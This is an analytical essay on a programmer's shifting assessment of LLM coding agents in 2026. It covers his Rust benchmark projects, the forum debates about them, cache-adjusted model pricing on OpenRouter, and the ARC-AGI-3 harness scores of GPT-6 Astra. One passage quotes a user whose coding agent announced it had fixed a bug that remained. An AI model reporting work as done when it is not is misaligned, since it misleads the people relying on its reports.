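The PyPI page for *nndex* 0.2.1 still had a placeholder instead of benchmark results. The library saves search results by default, so a benchmark that repeats a search would mostly measure how quickly nndex looks up a saved answer. A fair comparison with numpy would need to turn this feature off or use a new search each time.

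On the same page, Woolf said Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had helped write most of the code, but he had reviewed all of it and added many tests. This process is much closer to ordinary software development than to vibe coding. He was not an expert in Rust and said he could not vouch for the style of the agents' code, so his review was better suited to finding wrong answers than bad Rust.

### Could faster code still be copied?

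Critics often say that models merely reproduce code from GitHub, the site where many programmers publish their work. Woolf replied that code faster than anything that exists "can't have been stolen and must be an original approach".

The agents can't have copied the Python HDBSCAN library word for word, because their version was several times as fast. But Woolf compared each program with only one or two others, and a faster one might exist elsewhere. Treeboost had beaten the agents' first attempt by 4x, so the best existing program is easy to overlook.

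Faster code can also come from combining known techniques. According to PyPI, nndex uses an existing library called rayon to divide work among processor cores, and another, simsimd, to process several numbers at once. BLAS is older than both. The agents may have combined these in a way nobody had tried for this task, which would be useful engineering and more than copying. But it would not show that they had invented a new method, and a speed test does not show whether code is faster because of a new method or a new combination of old ones.

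### How far Woolf changed his mind

Woolf concluded that Opus 4.5 and its successors were "an order of magnitude better" at coding than models released only months earlier. The timings can't show this, because they compare the finished programs with other libraries, not with code from Sonnet 4.5. His better evidence is that Opus and Codex kept completing difficult projects, including a kind of Rust program that earlier models had repeatedly failed to write. He said some of the tasks would have taken him months.

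In the Hacker News thread that minimaxir (2026) opened for the post, one commenter credited the results to a detailed AGENTS.md and to having someone who knew Rust in charge. Woolf was not a Rust expert, but he knew the algorithms, had written earlier versions of several of the programs and was good at finding bugs. He thought agents worked best for people who knew a little about many things and enough about the subject to recognise a bad result.

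He urged anyone who had been disappointed by agents before November 2025 to try them again, preferably with an AGENTS.md written for their own field. He had also started rustlearn, a Rust version of scikit-learn, Python's standard machine learning library. Despite his success with code, he still did not use language models for his writing.

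## 2026: accusations of hype and judgments of newer models

After changing his mind about coding agents, Woolf found that his honest opinion sounded like the marketing he disliked. In his February 2026 post, he complained that nobody could publicly call Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than models released months earlier "without sounding like an AI hype booster clickbaiting". His July post, *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents* (Woolf, 2026), still praised a new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

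He had made the same claim on Hacker News earlier in February. He said people accused him of clickbait on the grounds that "I haven't had success with Opus 4.5 so you must be lying". One user replied that Claude Code had worked on a bug for ten minutes, explained the cause in detail and announced a fix, but the bug remained. Another, who used agents daily, agreed that the newest models usually succeeded but knew engineers who had seen all of them fail on routine work. That user called "order of magnitude" an obvious exaggeration.

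The phrase normally means about tenfold, and Woolf did not say what had grown tenfold. Suppose an older model gets each step of a job right 70% of the time and a newer one 97%. The newer model makes a tenth as many mistakes but succeeds on a single step only 1.4 times as often. If the job has ten steps and the errors are independent, the older model finishes it correctly about 3% of the time and the newer one about 74%. People with short tasks and people with long ones could therefore honestly give very different accounts of the same two models. Nobody in the argument had measured these rates, so the example shows only how Woolf could have been right by one measure and wrong by another.

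### Replies to the February post

Willison (2026), in *27th February 2026*, called the post "very much worth your time". On Hacker News, he described Woolf as rewriting scikit-learn in Rust and making it much faster. This description was generous, because rustlearn was unfinished and Woolf had released only some of the code he had timed.

Other programmers had noticed a similar change. In *10 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"*, Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and Paul Ford, a former head of a software firm, who had cleaned up a large data set with Claude Code and would once have charged $350,000 for the job. Willison attributed the change to small improvements that had carried the models across an "invisible capability line", an explanation that fits the ten-step example.

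Several experienced people reporting the same thing is better evidence than one person's word. But a collection of posts about a turning point will leave out programmers who did not notice one, so it has some of the same weakness as the cherry-picked demonstrations of 2020.

The commenter who credited Woolf's results to expert steering also argued that vague prompts had produced mediocre work, because a model without guidance drifts towards the average of its training data. Willison's word-cloud tool is slight evidence against this because a passing remark in Woolf's post had prompted the request, but Willison did not say how good the tool was. Another reader thought agents helped people more if they were already skilled. Woolf's experience fits that view and limits how far his results apply to beginners. A fair test would give experts and beginners the same tasks, with and without an AGENTS.md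 file.

The sharpest exchange in the thread minimaxir opened was about whether Claude could write usable code. The user ivraatiems said that Claude, with guidance, often wrote code as good as their own. Colleagues who thought the tools useless had attributed this to poor skills, a bad codebase or luck. rudiksz rejected the claim "out of hand", having seen what Claude could and could not do. Willison replied that anyone not getting usable code from modern Claude did not know how to use it.

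The exchange repeated the old argument over GPT-3's prompts, except that one side now also dismissed successes it had not seen. Neither side gave a task, a prompt or any code. Woolf had published prompts and code for several of his projects, so readers could inspect his successes, but finished projects alone do not show how often attempts failed.

On Lobsters, another programmers' forum, some readers of Woolf's post objected to the word "skeptic" in its title. One quoted an earlier post in which Woolf said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made him rethink his view of coding assistants, and suggested that having been a sceptic until now was his "shtick". Another replied that doubting particular tools at particular times, as Woolf had, is different from belonging to a community that opposes LLMs. The second reader's description is fairer, though the title could lead people to expect someone who had once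 opposed LLMs outright.

The Lobsters readers also disagreed about Rust. One said that almost every model had written the Rust they wanted on the first try. Others remembered Claude 4 struggling with Axum, a framework for web servers, or repeatedly failing to satisfy Rust's memory rules, and one said this hardly ever happened from version 4.5 onwards. This gives Woolf some support from other people's code, but it doesn't show that the improvement came from Opus, because there was also a Sonnet 4.5, which had not impressed him.

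Independent timings of rustlearn would better answer people who doubted Woolf's speed figures. He had called the name an "extreme placeholder" and told readers to follow him on Bluesky for news of a release. His May and July posts did not announce one or give new timings, and it is unclear whether he has released the library since. People searching for it may find an older Rust machine learning library called *rustlearn*, by another developer, which ecosyste.ms lists as last updated in 2021.

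### Hy3 and the price of popularity

In May 2026 Woolf looked at a different kind of evidence, how much people use a model. OpenRouter gives programmers access to most LLMs through a single API and publishes how many tokens its customers use with each one. On 25 May he found two models ahead of Claude in token use by more than 50%. He already knew one of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model. He had never heard of the other, Hy3 preview, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, and a search of Hacker News found no discussion of it.

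Tencent's published coding benchmarks did not explain the demand. Woolf called them "oddly honest" because Hy3 scored worse than other Chinese open models. A company has little reason to publish unflattering scores, so they are easier to believe than flattering ones. After some testing he described as unscientific, Woolf agreed that Hy3 was in the same class as those models and not close to Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

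Woolf then checked possible explanations for Hy3's usage. OpenRouter had offered Hy3 free until about 8 May, but usage did not fall sharply when customers had to pay. Making a model the default in a popular app can also push it up the rankings, but the top five apps accounted for less than 1% of Hy3's activity. The usage had been steady for weeks, so faking it would have been very expensive. The remaining explanation was price, as Hy3 cost $0.066 per million input tokens, compared with $0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

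Those stated prices are misleading, however. An LLM keeps no memory between API requests, so an agent must resend the whole conversation at every step. Woolf calculated from Hy3's usage data that 98% of the tokens were input. Providers cache (store) text they have already processed and charge less when they can reuse it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically charge 10% of the normal input price for cached text. DeepSeek charged 2% for V4 Flash, while SiliconFlow, the only company serving Hy3 through OpenRouter, charged 44%.

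Let p be the stated price, h the share of input tokens that come from the cache, and c the cached price as a fraction of p. The customer pays p for the uncached share, 1 − h, and pc for the cached share, h. The effective input price is therefore

p(1 − h + hc).

OpenRouter publishes effective prices, so the formula can also be solved for the hit rate, h. For DeepSeek, 0.10 × (1 − 0.98h) = 0.018, which makes h about 84%. This assumes that DeepSeek itself charged the stated $0.10.

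| Model and provider | Stated price per million input tokens | Cached price as a share of stated price | Effective price | Implied hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, from DeepSeek | $0.10 | 2% | $0.018 | 84% |
| Hy3 preview, from SiliconFlow | $0.066 | 44% | $0.034 | 87% |

Hy3 costs nearly twice as much, although it looks a third cheaper. The hit rates are almost the same, so the cache discount explains the reversal. If SiliconFlow had also charged 2% for cached text, Hy3's effective price would have been about $0.010. Hy3 is cheaper when both hit rates are equal and below about 56%, so it could suit jobs that rarely send the same text twice.

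Woolf first gave 98% as the share of tokens that were input, then mistakenly treated it as the share of costs. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the 2% of tokens that are output make up about 9% of the bill before caching, and about 36% when caching cuts the input price to 18% of its stated level. A full comparison of the two models would therefore need their output prices too.

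DeepSeek's low price also applied only when DeepSeek itself ran the model. Some customers may be unwilling or legally unable to send data to a company in China, and DeepSeek's policy on OpenRouter allowed it to train on their prompts. Most other providers of V4 Flash charged between 20% and 50% of the full price for cached text. At the same stated price and hit rate, their effective price would be between $0.033 and $0.058, about the same as Hy3's or higher. So price could still explain some of Hy3's popularity among customers who avoided DeepSeek's own service.

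Woolf guessed that one large app, unconnected with Tencent, was using Hy3 to process data. Given the figure for the top five apps, it would have to be one that OpenRouter did not list. He admitted that he still did not understand the ranking.

The post also mildly supports his 2025 argument that companies could profitably run open models without training them. Thirteen providers were offering DeepSeek V4 Flash through OpenRouter, though this does not show whether they made money.

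### GPT-5.6 Sol and the free resets

OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 recommended shorter prompts, which went against one of Woolf's habits. He picked out this tip among several from the guide on 9 July, in logickkk1's Hacker News thread *GPT-5.6*. When OpenAI replaced long, explicit system prompts with minimal ones in its internal tests, scores rose by roughly 10–15% and costs fell by 33–67%.

In February, Woolf had thought that a long AGENTS.md file might make the difference between good and bad results. He called the new tips interesting but did not say whether he would change his own prompts. OpenAI's figures come from its own tests and may not apply to Woolf's projects. The guide also still told users to state important constraints and how to judge success. Running the same tasks with his full file and with a shorter one would show which of his rules the newer model still needed.

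Another user in the thread suspected that models were wordy because companies charged by the token. Woolf answered that benchmarks measuring the cost of a whole task were becoming more popular and rewarded efficient output. A model that costs twice as much per token but uses a third as many tokens does the task for two thirds of the price.

Nine days later Woolf wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol "does live up to the hype". He had invented new projects as an excuse to test its limits, but he gave no scores or failure rates and left his other recent projects for a later post. His record of doubting new releases makes the praise more interesting, but it is still an informal impression, the kind he had expected to decide GPT-5's success.

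The post was mainly a complaint about free usage. Subscriptions to Claude Code and Codex have five-hour and weekly usage limits, and the companies sometimes reset the weekly limit early for everyone. OpenAI did this six times between 9 and 17 July and also gave users two resets they could save for up to 30 days. On Woolf's $100-a-month plan, a full weekly reset was worth about $25. But he usually had at least half his allowance left when one arrived, so he felt he had wasted about $12.

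By then Woolf was using Codex so heavily that he kept a browser window open to watch his usage and set phone reminders for the end of each limit. He wished OpenAI would provide the usage data so he could "just vibecode an app" to manage it. Although he had had little desire to try vibe coding in May 2025, he was now hurrying to think of projects before the next reset, and he wondered whether he was burnt out and needed a break.

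Woolf offered what he called a cynical explanation, that the resets were meant to keep heavy users from trying a rival when their allowance ran out. July had brought several competing models, including Grok 4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3. Companies do have this incentive, because a customer with free usage left has less reason to go elsewhere. But Woolf's only evidence was the timing, and companies also gave resets to make up for technical faults. His own case fits the theory poorly, since he was rarely close to running out when a reset came, and the frequent resets gave him a reason to go back to the $20 plan.

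### GPT-6 Astra and the AGI claim

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Much of the excitement was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by playing.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

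In kibae's Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*, Woolf linked to this analysis and said that the score was 62% in a like-for-like comparison with other models, "which is still notable". Many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that those figures came from different harnesses and that TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

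The score improved greatly with both harnesses. With the standard harness, it rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With OpenAI's harness, it reached 99.9%, up from the roughly 30% that an OpenAI employee in the thread estimated Sol would score.

Woolf chose the right figure for comparing models, but the higher one is also a real result. The OpenAI employee said the company's harness used the default settings of ChatGPT and Codex, so it better reflected what customers would get. How a harness handled memory also mattered a great deal. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score with the standard harness. Woolf's coding results are similarly hard to interpret, because he had changed his instructions and his model at about the same time.

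Neither score shows whether AGI has been achieved. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. Woolf did not mention AGI in his comment.

### The 2025 claims a year later

In May 2025 Woolf argued that the companies would disappoint their investors but the models were useful. The programmers' accounts from 2026 mostly concern usefulness. They are broader evidence than Woolf's three BuzzFeed projects, though they are still personal reports. Ford's account, as Willison quotes it, also suggests how both claims could be true. When his prompts worked out, Ford could use Claude's $200-a-month plan to do work in his spare time that he valued at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The valuation was his own, for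 work he did for fun, but very little of that value would have reached Anthropic. Woolf added little about investors' returns. In July he guessed that the weekly resets were "ludicrously expensive" for the companies, but probably a rounding error beside the billions of dollars they put into capital spending each year. That remark leaves open whether the spending will be profitable.
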